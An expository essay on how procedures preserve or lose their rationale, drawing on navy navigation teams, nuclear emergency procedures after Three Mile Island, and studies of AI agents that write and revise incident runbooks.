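Seifert and Hutchins describe a novice who knew a technique but did not see how it related to the goal. At noon the ship was directly west of the harbour entrance, and someone asked the novice how far west it should go if it had to be back at the harbour by 1600. The novice measured how far the ship could travel in an hour, then marked off four of those lengths westward from the harbour entrance. A more experienced quartermaster pointed out that the ship could not reach that mark and be back by 1600.

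Suppose the ship was one hour's travel from the harbour at noon. If it goes west for another x hours, it needs x + 1 hours to return, so x + (x + 1) = 4 and x = 1.5. It should turn round at 1330. With the novice's answer, it would reach the mark at 1500 and the harbour at 1900. Measuring distances with dividers is a sound procedure, and the novice carried it out correctly. But the novice forgot that the four hours also had to include the trip from the ship's noon position to the turning point.

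Bearing takers often have a similar problem. Seifert and Hutchins describe them as "meter readers", because they report a number without thinking of it as a direction. They know what the number is for, but the job gives them little reason to think about it. As a result, they miss errors they could recognize, such as reporting 145 degrees, which is south-east, while looking roughly north-east. Seifert and Hutchins suggest replacing the partial compass scale in the sight with the full circle of 360 degrees, to remind the bearing taker that the number stands for a direction. This would put some of the rationale into the instrument, where the bearing taker would see it at every sighting.

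The teams made surprisingly many errors but found and corrected almost all of them. This is partly because novices start by taking bearings and later move to jobs that process the results, so a plotter who receives a strange bearing has usually taken bearings before and can guess what went wrong. Some ships also have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations but watches how the team works and whether its answers fit the world outside. The evaluator is the part of the system that represents the goal of an accurate fix, but having one leaves one fewer person to do the calculations.

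### The gyrocompass failure

While the Palau was entering harbour, an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass, and the navigation team lost part of this stored reasoning. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, examined how the team responded.

The bearing takers could still sight landmarks, but without the gyrocompass they could read only relative bearings, which are angles measured from the ship's bow. To draw a line on the chart, the plotter needed true bearings, measured from north. The ship's heading now had to come from a magnetic compass, which has two errors. In the U.S. Navy's definitions, deviation is the error caused by iron near the compass, and variation is the error that arises because the magnetic and geographical poles are in different places. The deviation depends on the ship's heading, and the variation is printed on the chart. For every landmark, the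 team therefore had to work out

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing.

The navigator counts easterly errors as positive and westerly errors as negative, and subtracts 360 if the result is 360 or more. Suppose the compass heading is 350°, the deviation is 3° west and the variation is 14° east. The ship's true heading is 350 − 3 + 14 = 361, which becomes 1°. Landmarks at relative bearings of 40°, 75° and 290° then have true bearings of 41°, 76° and 291°.

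The arithmetic is simple, but mistakes can be serious. Leaving out the variation in this example would shift the line from a landmark 2,000 yards away by about 500 yards, and leaving out the deviation would shift it by about 105. Either omission turns all three lines by the same angle, which usually enlarges the triangle they form and so reveals the mistake. But if the ship is on the circle that passes through the three landmarks, the lines still meet at a single point, which is not the ship's true position.

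The order of the additions also matters. Working out each true bearing from the beginning takes nine additions per fix, or one every 20 seconds when fixes are three minutes apart. But the first three terms add up to the ship's true heading. If the heading stays steady during the sightings, calculating it once and adding it to each relative bearing takes only five additions.

This saving is easy to see on paper, but the team had many other ways to proceed. Four numbers can be added in pairs in 15 different ways, and only three of these produce the true heading as an intermediate sum. If either of two people can do each of the three additions, there are 15 × 2³ = 120 arrangements, even before the team decides whether to use paper or a calculator. The numbers also came from different places, with the relative bearings taken from the sides of the ship, the heading from a compass and the variation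 from the chart.

Hutchins describes what followed as a "rather chaotic search" through different ways of doing the calculation and sharing the work. The team tried and abandoned several arrangements before it settled on a stable one, which in retrospect looked like what one would hope to get from a designer. Some parts of the response seem to have come from conscious reflection. Others, particularly the division of the mental work, arose as individuals adapted to what they saw as the demands of their own tasks.

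An invented case shows how such adaptation can improve a team's method without anyone planning it. Suppose the plotter does all nine additions and falls behind. The recorder, who is waiting to pass on the next bearing, uses the time to work out the ship's true heading, because the heading is available before the bearings are. The plotter then has to add only one number to each bearing. The recorder wanted to avoid a delay, and the plotter was glad to have less to do. Together they have cut the additions from nine to five, although neither counted them or compared methods.

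A written emergency procedure, like those nuclear power plant crews use, could have assigned each addition to someone in advance. Its author would have had to work out the division of labour first, whereas on the Palau the division developed during the work.

### Did the organization find the solution first?

Hutchins concluded that the organization clearly discovered the solution before any of the participants did. The participants may have learned it afterwards, by forming a representation of an arrangement they were already using.

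This conclusion depends on what "discovering" means. A team can discover a better arrangement in the sense of starting to use it before any member could describe it. But the evidence does not show that the organization recognized the arrangement as better before its members did, or at all. The weaker claim is still surprising, because people normally assume that someone must have designed an efficient division of labour.

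Hutchins worked from recordings of what people said and did, which cannot establish that no participant had thought of the arrangement. If the team's recorder had silently decided "I'll do the heading from now on", the tape would sound the same as if the recorder had started doing it without a plan. However, a participant who had worked out the complete arrangement would probably have explained it to the others, since they had to cooperate and time was short. The recordings are therefore stronger evidence against a shared plan than against one person having worked out the arrangement privately. They also cover only one such incident.

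Even if Hutchins is right, the Palau's crew still had a goal. Throughout the emergency, the captain and the navigator wanted to bring the ship in safely. The plotter was trying to fix its position, and the people supplying the numbers knew that the plotter needed them. Each local adjustment was a small piece of means-end reasoning that someone did on the spot. The division of labour was a means that nobody had represented beforehand, but several people had in mind the end it served.

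On the Palau, people had the end and kept adjusting what they did until a workable means appeared. This is almost the reverse of the keep-service library, which stored a means without its end. Without the pressure to produce the next fix, the people on the Palau would have had little reason to adjust anything. The incident therefore supports the claim that an organization can acquire a useful procedure that nobody designed, but not that it can do so when none of its members has a relevant goal.

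The match between career paths and the flow of information may be another example. Seifert and Hutchins say it does not seem intentional, although it helps the team catch errors. It could be a side effect of giving beginners the easiest jobs, or it could have lasted because it helped, in which case selection partly took the place of deliberate design.

### Whether the team itself thinks

Critics of distributed cognition mostly accept Hutchins's observations but dispute his interpretation of them. Shalizi argues that nothing in Hutchins's book conflicts with the traditional view that individuals solve problems in their own heads and other people are part of the environment. On this view, slide rules and divided tasks help because of what individuals find easy or hard. Shalizi also objects to calling the chart the ship's internal representation, because it is external to the quartermaster.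 Shalizi sees nothing in the book that looks like a representation beyond those of individual people, whereas in a brain nobody can assign an idea to a particular neuron.

The gyrocompass failure best supports a reply to Shalizi, because by Hutchins's account no single person had the new division of labour in mind when the team began to use it. But it need not have been represented anywhere else either. It was a pattern in what several people did, like the chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early. Shalizi can therefore accept that the pattern appeared before any one person had it in mind and still deny that the ship represented it.

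The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have a more general objection to theories that extend cognition beyond the head. They argue that a tool may interact closely with someone's thinking without being part of it. They also hold that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas marks on paper have meaning only because people have agreed on what they mean. On this view, the chart is not part of the plotter's thinking, however much the plotter relies on it.

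Hutchins's reply depends on a broader definition of "cognition" as computation that can take place within one person or among people and their tools. He makes no special commitment about what kind of computation goes on inside each individual. The fix cycle is cognitive under that definition because it turns sightings into a position step by step. Adams and Aizawa could agree with this description and still say that it leaves out what makes a mind different from other systems that process information.

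The sociologist Graham Button criticized distributed cognition because he thought Hutchins had kept the picture of thinking as computation and merely spread it over more people and equipment. Button thought it would have been better to describe the sailors' work without that picture. By contrast, Latour, in the symposium with Keller and Bazerman, read Hutchins's book as leaving nothing of traditional psychology intact. Hutchins's own description of the team as a "cognitive and computational system" gives Button some support.

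These disputes don't change who knew what on the Palau. A bearing taker could report a number without thinking about the ship's position, whether or not the team as a whole counts as a thinker. The disputes matter more for the claim that the organization "discovered" something, since a reader who denies that organizations think will prefer "arrived at".

Latour also noted that a defender of the traditional view might object that the sailors' work looks simple only because people such as Galileo and Mercator had already done the hard thinking that went into the instruments and charts. He answered that great discoveries are also the work of whole communities and their equipment, so the same analysis applies to them. That may be true of mapmaking, but the reasoning still had to happen at some earlier time. Whether one navigator or a whole community invented the three-minute rule, someone had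 to notice that three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and that a twentieth of a 2,000-yard mile is 100 yards.

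## Emergency procedures in nuclear power plants

Nuclear engineers try to work out emergency responses years in advance, whereas the crew of the Palau had to find a new routine during the emergency itself. The engineers write these responses into emergency procedures, which a plant's crew must follow step by step. They rewrote the procedures after the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, in which operators followed a rule that did not fit the situation.

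### The rule against filling the pressurizer

The water that cools a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island reaches 500 to 600°F but stays liquid because it is under high pressure, as in a pressure cooker. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explains that a tank called the pressurizer, which holds both water and steam, keeps the pressure at the right level.

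Operators learned not to let the pressurizer fill with water, or "go solid". The steam in the pressurizer acts as a cushion because it compresses much more easily than water. Without it, a small change in the water's temperature or volume can make the pressure jump enough to damage the system. Operators also used the pressurizer's water level to judge how much water the whole system held. The rest of the system is normally full, so any gain or loss of water changes the level in the pressurizer.

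On the day of the accident, a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened and then stuck. A light in the control room showed that the electric power used to open the valve was off, so the operators assumed the valve had closed. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

A leak there makes the level misleading. As steam escapes, the pressure falls and water elsewhere in the system begins to boil. The new steam takes up space in the pipes and the reactor vessel and pushes water up into the pressurizer.

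| Cause | Pressure | Level in the pressurizer | Water in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps add too much water | Rises | Rises | Increases |
| A pipe leaks low in the system | Falls | Falls | Decreases |
| A valve leaks at the top of the pressurizer | Falls | Rises | Decreases |

According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), emergency pumps started automatically and injected 1,000 gallons of water a minute, but the operators cut the flow to less than 100 because they feared that the pressurizer would fill completely with water. The system lost about 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes, or 320 a minute on average, so the reduced flow replaced less than a third of the loss. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage. The Commission concluded that full injection would have prevented the damage even with the valve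 stuck open.

The rule stored an action, cutting back the water, and its condition, that the pressurizer was filling. It left out the assumption that a high level in the pressurizer meant plenty of water. An operator who had that assumption in mind might have noticed that the pressure was falling, which too much water would not cause.

This is easier to see now than it was in the control room. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook describe experiments in which people who knew how an event had ended overestimated how predictable it had been, even after being warned about this bias. Woods and Cook recommend judging an action by what the person knew and wanted at the time. By that standard, the operators reasoned well enough from ends to means, because they wanted to protect the system and their training had taught them that a full pressurizer endangered it.

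### From events to symptoms

Emergency procedures at the time were mainly event-based. Each dealt with one type of accident, such as a broken steam pipe, and the crew had to diagnose the accident before choosing a procedure. The operators at Three Mile Island did not know they had a leak, so even a perfect procedure for leaks would not have helped them. Event-based procedures also work badly when two things fail at once and no procedure covers the combination.

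Westinghouse's *Procedures Development and Maintenance* recounts that after the Three Mile Island accident, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set requirements for how plants prepare, write and maintain their procedures. The owners of Westinghouse-designed reactors produced a common set of guidelines, and each plant adapted them. These guidelines added symptom-based procedures, which start from instrument readings, so a crew can use them without first knowing why the core is too hot.

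*Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* (1985), written for a plant in Alabama, explains the system. Three physical barriers keep radioactive material away from the public: the fuel with its metal cladding, the reactor's cooling system, and the containment building. To keep them intact, the crew has to maintain six safety functions, in this order of priority:

1. **Subcriticality:** keep the nuclear chain reaction shut down.
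2. **Core cooling:** carry heat away from the fuel.
3. **Heat sink:** keep enough water in the steam generators to take heat from the reactor's cooling water.
4. **Integrity:** protect the reactor vessel from cracking, which can happen if it cools too fast or comes under high pressure while cold.
5. **Containment:** keep the containment building intact.
6. **Inventory:** keep the amount of cooling water within its normal range.

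The order follows the barriers outwards from the fuel. Subcriticality comes first because the emergency systems can remove only the heat of radioactive decay, which is at most a few percent of normal power. Inventory comes last because it covers only amounts of water that are abnormal but still sufficient to cool the core. A dangerous shortage already counts as a failure of core cooling.

Pressurizer level was the reading that most worried the operators at Three Mile Island in 1979, and they responded to a high level by cutting back emergency injection. It now falls under coolant inventory, the safety function with the lowest priority. According to PSEG Nuclear's *Critical Safety Function Status Trees*, if the level is high and emergency injection is flowing, the crew at the Salem plant in New Jersey returns to the procedure it was already using.

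The new system still includes event-based procedures. After a reactor shuts down, the crew checks that the automatic systems are working and tries to identify the accident. If it succeeds, the crew follows the procedure for that accident while monitoring the six functions.

### The core cooling tree

The crew monitors each function with a status tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a colour. The core cooling tree at Farley uses thermocouples (temperature sensors) at the top of the core and subcooling, the number of degrees by which the water is below its boiling point. Subcooling depends on pressure. Water at 550°F is about 100 degrees below its boiling point at 2,250 pounds per square inch, but it boils if the pressure falls to 1,000.

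1. Are the thermocouples below 1,200°F? If at least five read higher, the status is red. Most of the water has gone, and the fuel is heating steam. The crew goes to the procedure for inadequate core cooling.
2. If they are below 1,200°F, is subcooling greater than 23°F? If so, the status is green and the tree ends here.
3. If not, are the thermocouples below 700°F? If at least five read higher, the status is orange, because the steam leaving the core is hotter than boiling water could make it. If they are below 700°F, the status is yellow, and a third procedure deals with water at its boiling point.

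After a red result, the crew must stop the event-based procedure and restore the function at once. After an orange, the crew first checks the remaining trees for a red, then deals with the most important orange. After a yellow, the operator decides whether to act, and a green needs no action. The crew ranks results by colour first, then by the order of the functions, so it deals with a red for containment before an orange for core cooling.

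If a crew had used this tree at Three Mile Island after the water began to boil, the temperature would have passed the first question but the subcooling would have failed the second, giving at least a yellow result. (The reactor there came from another manufacturer, but the physics is the same.) The crew could have reached that result without knowing about the valve, and the tree does not use the pressurizer level. The Farley document states that crews should keep emergency water flowing when subcooling is lost. However, a yellow result would not have required the crew to act on it.

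At Salem, the crew first goes through all six trees on paper and gives the results to the control room supervisor. The crew then monitors the trees continuously, although the supervisor may reduce this to every 15 minutes once the plant is stable and no tree is worse than yellow. A computer also displays the trees, but the crew has to check most of its readings against the control room instruments before acting on them. A technical adviser concentrates on the trees and looks for unexpected trends, a job similar to the evaluator's on a navy ship.

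Status trees specify which functions the procedure steps serve, how to tell whether each function is being maintained, and which to restore first. Event-based procedures had largely left these matters to the crew. A status tree is therefore a goal-representing component, but it can select only from existing procedures.

### Where the reasons are kept

The trees and procedures still omit most of the reasoning behind their numbers, which is given in background documents. For each question in a tree, the Farley document gives its purpose, its basis and the instruments used to answer it. According to the entry for 1,200°F, analysts chose this temperature after studying accidents in which cooling fails, and the tree requires five high readings because some thermocouples may fail and read high. An engineer who fits more reliable sensors can therefore reconsider whether five is still the right number.

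When conditions in the containment building are bad enough to distort the instruments, the crew has to allow a much larger margin of subcooling. In 1985 this margin was 189°F at one Farley reactor and 223°F at the other, and the plant expected modifications to reduce both to about 78°F. Someone who knew only the original figures would have no reason to change them after the modifications.

The recorded reason can even help a reader find errors in the document itself. After a normal shutdown, the number of neutrons in the core falls by about half every minute for a time. The Farley entry on this first describes a markedly slower fall as unsatisfactory, but its last sentence calls the same fall satisfactory. A reader with only that last sentence would follow the mistake, whereas the explanation makes it clear which statement is wrong.

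Background documents are too long to consult during an emergency. One revision of the *Westinghouse Owners Group Emergency Response Guidelines* (Petras and Walsh) runs to 3,040 pages. The main readers of the background documents are the people who adapt the guidelines to a plant, the instructors who train its crews, and the regulators who review the result. Operators learn the reasons for the steps during training and have to remember them when they use the procedures.

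Operators sometimes need training to answer a question in a procedure correctly. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) describes a step in which operators check whether the pressure in all steam generators is "stable or increasing", in order to detect one that is leaking steam or water. But the pressure also falls when the crew deliberately cools the plant, so training and background documents tell operators to treat that fall as "stable or increasing". An operator who took the words literally during a deliberate cooldown would give the wrong answer. This is a practical example of the philosophical argument that a rule needs a reader who knows how to apply it.

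### Crews in 38 simulated emergencies

In a study for the NRC, Roth and colleagues examined whether crews with detailed procedures still need to work out for themselves what is happening. Eleven crews from each of two plants took part, including working shifts and office staff with operating licences. Most crews had four or five members. The researchers filmed them in full-scale training simulators and analysed 38 cases, looking for anything the crews did that no step in the procedures specified.

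There were two types of accident, each in two versions. In one, water leaked from the reactor's cooling system into a low-pressure system that removes heat after a shutdown. In the other, the steam generators lost their water supply while a relief valve on the pressurizer leaked, as at Three Mile Island.

| Accident | What the procedures left open | What most crews did |
|---|---|---|
| Leak that bursts a pipe in the auxiliary building | A step told crews to find and isolate the leak, but not how. | Found a good explanation (8 of 11 crews) |
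| Leak that spreads to a third cooling system | A procedure for such leaks existed, but the steps did not always lead to it. | Searched for the leak themselves and tried to isolate it |
| Water supply lost for good | Crews could start emergency injection "if conditions degrade". | Waited until a more explicit criterion applied |
| Water supply lost, then restored | Some of the steps that came next would have cut it off again. | Recognized that those steps did not fit |

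In the first accident, the low-pressure system released water into a tank inside the containment building, and the tank burst. This was hard to diagnose because the radiation suggested an ordinary leak in that building. An early alarm pointed to the low-pressure system, but only five crews noticed it among the many others. Four of those five soon identified the problem. Of the six crews that missed the alarm, four identified the problem only after an instructor, playing a worker in the auxiliary building, phoned with evidence of it. Another worked it out by tracing what flowed into the tank and checking a printout of past alarms, and the last never located it. No procedure had told the crews to check the low-pressure system early on, and once the pipe burst, it was too late to isolate the leak.

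Three crews in this accident began with an implausible explanation and later replaced it with a better one. In each crew, the better explanation came from someone other than the person who had suggested the first.

In the third accident, emergency injection would have made up for the leaking valve but might have delayed the return of the normal water supply. An earlier step in the procedure was to block automatic injection, so the crews had to weigh these effects themselves. Most did not realize that the choice was theirs, and few showed signs of considering both effects. A brief caution in the procedure left room for judgment, but it did not mention the two goals or define "degrade".

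The fourth accident arose from a conflict between two procedures that each made sense separately. The crews had restored the water supply by an unusual route, then returned to an earlier procedure written for the normal one. For this kind of conflict, the guidelines' background document warned that "some judgment is required by the operator" to avoid undoing a critical step. Most crews used judgment and skipped the steps that would have stopped the water. Two crews, however, mistook the pressure drop from the leaking valve for an effect of their own cooling of the plant, and decided against emergency injection.

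In every accident, at least one crew, or about 10% of the crews, had difficulty finding the cause and responding to it. The researchers had designed the accidents to be difficult, so this is not an estimate of how often crews or procedures fail in general. It supports their conclusion that the procedures had greatly reduced, but not eliminated, the need for crews to work out the cause and a response during an emergency.

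### Strict adherence and judgment

The main argument for following procedures strictly is that the people who wrote them could spend months analysing an accident that a crew has to handle in minutes. Even *Integrated System Design* (Naikar and Elix, 2016), which argues that workplaces should help people adapt, acknowledges that adapting can involve complex reasoning under time pressure, conflicting goals and considerable stress. The two crews that blamed the cooling show how such reasoning can go wrong.

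Three Mile Island supports this side. The operators were following a rule when they overrode an automatic safety system that was working properly. A strict instruction to leave the injection on until subcooling returned would have protected the core better than relying on their judgment.

But someone first had to recognize that the instruction was needed. Naikar and Elix argue that nobody can write a procedure for every complication, and that unforeseen events are the greatest threat to complex systems. In the fourth simulated accident, a crew that followed every step literally would have cut off the water it had just restored. A special instruction would resolve that conflict, but each addition lengthens the procedures, and new combinations of faults will still occur.

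Knowing the reason for a rule can make it safer to depart from it. Naikar and Elix cite a fire department whose procedures prohibit teams from approaching a fire from opposite sides, because one team can push the fire towards the other. Yet one firefighter described an incident in which opposing hoses were the main tactic. The department accepts such improvisations if they serve its goals and are unlikely to harm anyone. Firefighters who know why the rule exists can check whether the danger is present rather than guess.

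Accident reports alone cannot show how much freedom crews should have to depart from procedures. Woods and Cook report a study in which anaesthetists rated the same care as substandard when the patient did badly and acceptable when the outcome was neutral. Investigators with the same bias would fault a crew for improvising after one disaster and for following procedures too rigidly after another. Simulations are better evidence because every crew faces much the same accident, whatever it decides.

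In Roth and colleagues' simulations, most crews kept working through the procedures and used their own judgment where a step did not fit or gave too little guidance. This seems better than relying on procedures or judgment alone, but it requires enough people as well as knowledge. Someone has to keep carrying out the steps while someone else looks for the leak, and balancing these two jobs was among the hardest parts of the leak accidents, even for crews of four or five.

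## AI agents that write and revise runbooks

Some software companies now have AI agents that can propose changes to a runbook after every incident. Google Cloud reports that Google's reliability engineers have developed agents that continuously monitor playbooks and improve them based on their use during incidents. Agents can also generate new playbooks from incidents. Google gives no figures for how many playbooks the agents have changed or how much the changes have helped.

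### From an engineer's actions to a playbook

A Google Cloud white paper describes IRM-Analyzer, a program that builds a timeline of an incident from engineers' chat messages, notes and typed commands. The timeline includes key events, actions such as restarting a task, the tools engineers used and the hypotheses they considered. Google uses the timelines to refine playbooks and to train and test other agents.

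A hypothesis is only part of the reason for an action. Suppose an engineer writes in the chat, "New release looks bad, draining cell 12", which means moving the cell's traffic to other machines. The timeline can record both the action and the suspected cause, so a playbook based on it could include the instruction to drain a cell if errors rise after a release. But the engineer may also have known that it was three in the morning and the other cells had plenty of room. Google notes that draining a cell can be low-risk in normal conditions and high-risk during a regional peak. If nobody typed this consideration in the chat, the timeline will not contain it, and the playbook may leave out the condition that made the action safe.

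Google also keeps a narrower record of how engineers mitigate incidents. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, a program suggests exactly what the engineer did, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. The resulting "golden" label might give the program and version that the engineer rolled back, but not the reason. Google counts an agent's proposed mitigation as correct only if it matches the label exactly. A language model separately grades the agent's reasoning against timelines that people have checked.

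Agents have to record more of their reasons than people do. Google's AI Operator responds to alerts and can consult playbooks. It can act alone in minor incidents but needs a person's approval for critical operations. It must log the signals it used, the hypotheses it considered, why it chose an action and how confident it was. A playbook based on one of these logs could therefore contain more of the rationale than one based on an engineer's commands, if the agent writing the playbook includes that rationale.

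### The Amazon study

D'Antonio and Xie (2025) studied one such system at Amazon Web Services in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*. They followed the team behind an online data reporting service for 17 weeks and 232 incidents. Eight engineers, who also developed the service, took turns on call. The agents used Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025.

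An incident went through these steps:

1. An alarm or a customer opened a ticket.
2. An agent searched the team's runbooks and design documents. It could then inspect logs and look up its responses to earlier tickets.
3. The agent commented on the ticket with a likely cause, its confidence and recommended actions. The median wait for this comment was 36 seconds, and the average cost per incident was 1.2 cents.
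4. An engineer resolved the problem.
5. In the second phase of the study, another agent compared the first assessment with the steps that had actually resolved the ticket. It treated any difference as a gap in the runbooks and proposed edits.
6. An engineer could turn the proposal into a change request for a colleague to review.

The instructions for the comparing agent include a sample ticket. In it, some data failed to load, and an engineer ran a query, found that the records of how the data was divided were corrupted, and recreated them with a command. The agent should notice that the runbook has no procedure for this. Its report must contain a proposed procedure, the necessary commands, and the root cause if the ticket gives one. The report has no field for why the procedure works, so an edit in this format will usually be an action with its conditions.

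The table combines the study's weekly figures.

| | First phase (8 weeks) | Second phase (9 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Words in the documents, first and last week | 61,392 and 75,662 | 75,892 and 81,858 |
| Changes to the documents | 28 | 21 |
| Changes per 100 tickets | 36 | 14 |
| Average days to resolve an alarm ticket | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Average days to resolve a customer ticket | 7.8 | 9.6 |

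The runbooks grew by a third, from about 61,000 words to 82,000, but about 70% of the growth came in the first phase, before any agent proposed edits. In the second phase the engineers made fewer changes, although they had twice as many tickets. They may already have filled the most obvious gaps, or they may have been too busy, since the weeks with the most tickets had few changes per ticket. The figures don't show that the proposals led to more writing. D'Antonio and Xie's text gives 28 changes for the whole study, but that is the total for the first phase alone, and their tables add up to 49.

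The evidence on repair times is also weak. The weekly average for alarm tickets fell from 12.9 days in the third week to less than one day in the eighth, but in the second phase it fluctuated between about one day and nearly nine. D'Antonio and Xie conclude that engineers resolved incidents faster, yet both kinds of ticket took slightly longer on average in the second phase than in the first. The study had no control group and includes no repair times from before the agent was deployed. Google Cloud reports that, in a controlled comparison, a tool that suggests a likely cause to the on-call engineer reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%, but this comparison tested advice during incidents rather than revised playbooks.

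The engineers liked the Amazon system and wanted to keep it. They accepted most of its suggestions, and a reviewer caught one that included an instruction to check a nonexistent log file. D'Antonio and Xie also scored how distinctive the words in each document were, to see whether the documents had become more specific. The score fell slightly, but they doubted that it measured specificity.

### New failures and the agent's own feedback

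The agent could not write a runbook for a new kind of failure because, according to D'Antonio and Xie, it had no reference. When a faulty internal library caused an incident that no document covered, the agent found only a loosely related runbook on dependency problems. An engineer solved the incident by intuition and then wrote the runbook. The comparing agent gets its new material from what people record in tickets, and someone who solves a problem by intuition may record very little.

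An agent can still be useful by passing on people's solutions quickly. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes Vigil, an agent that supports customers of the cloud provider Volcano Engine. During one emergency, Vigil learned a temporary workaround from a human analyst's reply and a support document. In the next emergency, it offered the workaround before an analyst stepped in.

D'Antonio and Xie advise teams to treat runbooks as the agent's decision-making logic and to review changes to them as carefully as changes to code for business rules. The agent consults the runbooks before anything else, so a new sentence can change what it recommends in the next incident. A team can't count on the agent to ignore a doubtful step, as an experienced engineer might.

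They also advise against letting the agent read its own feedback, because doing so can reinforce bad solutions. For example, suppose the agent wrongly blames the database for a slow report and says so in a comment. When another report is slow, it takes that comment as evidence against the database and adds a second one, which makes the mistake look like a pattern. Human review prevents this only if the reviewer notices the error. If the reviewer approves a mistaken edit, the agent will find it in the runbook and give it more weight than an old comment.

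A procedure can also become useless without causing any incident. When someone resolves a ticket, the comparing agent looks for steps that the runbooks lack. It has the same limitation as ChatHTN, which queries a language model only when its own methods fail. D'Antonio and Xie built nothing to remove outdated advice, although some participants suggested regular audits. In *Diviner* (2026), which describes an agent that diagnoses faults in large-scale infrastructure, the people who own each service write its procedures and are expected to retire stale ones.

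### Microsoft's troubleshooting guides

Microsoft calls its runbooks troubleshooting guides. *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are more than 50,000 of them, used by over 60,000 people every month. Microsoft's first AI systems for working on these guides only reorganized existing ones so that a program could follow them.

*Nissist* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to divide guides into small units. Each unit states its purpose, called an intent, and an action, and links each possible outcome of the action to the intent of another unit. In one example, two services lose their connection, and the first action is to query the network monitor. If its readings are mostly zero, the problem is real, and the next intent is to find out whether other groups of machines have it too.

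Nissist searches its units by intent, which SHOP's methods do not record. It can therefore combine steps from different teams' guides into a sequence that no single guide contains. When the guides are outdated or incomplete, it also adds solutions from engineers' discussions of past incidents.

An and colleagues tested Nissist with 20 engineers and five incidents. It resolved 77% of the simple cases and 53% of the hard ones without human intervention. Compared with working by hand, it reduced the time to mitigate simple cases by 99% and hard ones by 95%. Five incidents are too few to show how well it would handle others.

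Its successors still depended on good guides. *Intent-based System Design and Operation* (2025) describes Llexus, which converts a guide into an executable plan but needs high-quality guides written by people. In *StepFly* (2025), Mao, Li and colleagues examined 92 guides from nine teams and found that most were not good enough for this kind of use. Unclear or imprecise instructions made up 37% of the flaws, and problems with database queries another 27%. Many guides were sparse notes whose writers had left out things they knew.

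Engineers therefore revised the guides before StepFly used them. A language model then converted each guide into a graph of steps, and agents carried out the steps in the order the graph allowed. In a test with 15 guides and 80 past incidents, StepFly with GPT-4.1 reached the right conclusion by the right path 94% of the time, compared with 71% for a general-purpose agent with the same guides. More than 70 teams have used a prototype, which reduced the median time to mitigate incidents by about 34%. It mostly diagnoses problems and leaves the repair to engineers.

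The order of steps in a guide can mislead a reader. One of StepFly's guides, for a service that has become less available, has the reader check first for known errors, then for faulty code changes, and finally for trouble in another service that this one depends on. The other service was the cause in about 73% of the incidents. The three checks are independent, but because this wasn't written in the guide, an agent had to work through the two less likely causes first. Engineers who knew the service changed a few sentences to allow all three checks at once.

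### Guides copied from engineers' comments

Mao and colleagues left writing guides for new problems to future work. FixItFlow, also from Microsoft, writes new guides from resolved incidents that have at least six comments by engineers. It has a language model summarize the incidents, then combines the summaries into a guide with sections on symptoms, diagnosis and mitigation. The model must copy every command character by character from a comment. If an engineer wrote only "restarted service", the guide must include a note that the command is missing.

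This rule prevents the model from inventing commands, but it limits a guide to what engineers typed. The model also looks for engineers' explanations of their actions, so a guide can include a reason if somebody wrote one down. But when there is too much text to process, FixItFlow takes the shorter comments first to cover more incidents. An explanation is usually longer than a report of an action, so this probably removes reasons before it removes actions.

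Unnikrishnan and colleagues asked 26 engineers to rate the guides.

| Question | Positive ratings |
|---|---|
| Is the guide clear? | 61.5% |
| Do its steps follow a logical order? | 42.3% |
| Is it factually correct? | 42.3% |
| Is it complete? | 23.1% |
| Are you satisfied with it overall? | 19.2% |

Only 13 engineers said whether they would adopt the new guide with minor edits, and the average answer of 0.23 suggests that three would. Unnikrishnan and colleagues also report that engineers mitigated incidents about 2.3 times faster when a guide was available. That figure compares incidents with and without guides, so it doesn't show that the generated guides saved any time. Incidents with guides may also be easier to resolve because they are familiar.

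### An agent that records its own solutions

*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Self-Defining Operator (SDO), an agent that deploys an application and keeps it running. SDO does its own troubleshooting, so it has its own reasoning to record. When something breaks, it considers a possible cause, works out what it should observe if that cause is right, and checks. After the repair, it writes a playbook on how to recognize the cause and fix it.

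It also writes a detector, a short program that watches for signs of the fault without using a language model. For example, if a service fails because it refers to a configuration file that does not exist, the detector looks for any service with such a reference and passes the names of the service and the file to the playbook. Like HTN-Maker, SDO replaces the specific names from the first case with variables.

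Li and colleagues let SDO learn from 50 incidents, then tested it on 60 others and compared it with the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) without a memory.

| | Median time with SDO's memory | Median time without memory | Solved with memory | Solved without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 incidents with known faults in a new form | 282 seconds | 584 seconds | 60% | 63.3% |
| 30 incidents with new faults | Similar | Similar | 56.7% | 56.7% |

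The playbooks roughly halved the time for known faults but did not help SDO solve more incidents, so their value depends on how often faults return. According to a figure cited in *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026), 36.2% of incidents with recorded guides occur at least twice.

In another of Li and colleagues' tests, a series of 200 incidents, an agent that searched summaries of its own past work solved only 31.8%, while an agent with no memory solved 62.7%. The first agent tended to settle on a past incident that looked relevant and pursue the same explanation, even when later evidence pointed to a different one. SDO also reads what it has written, but it solved 65.4%. Before it uses a playbook, it checks that the playbook's conditions hold in the running system, and it has to keep working until the application passes its health checks. The warning about an agent's own feedback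 therefore seems to apply mainly when the agent reuses its conclusions without testing them again.

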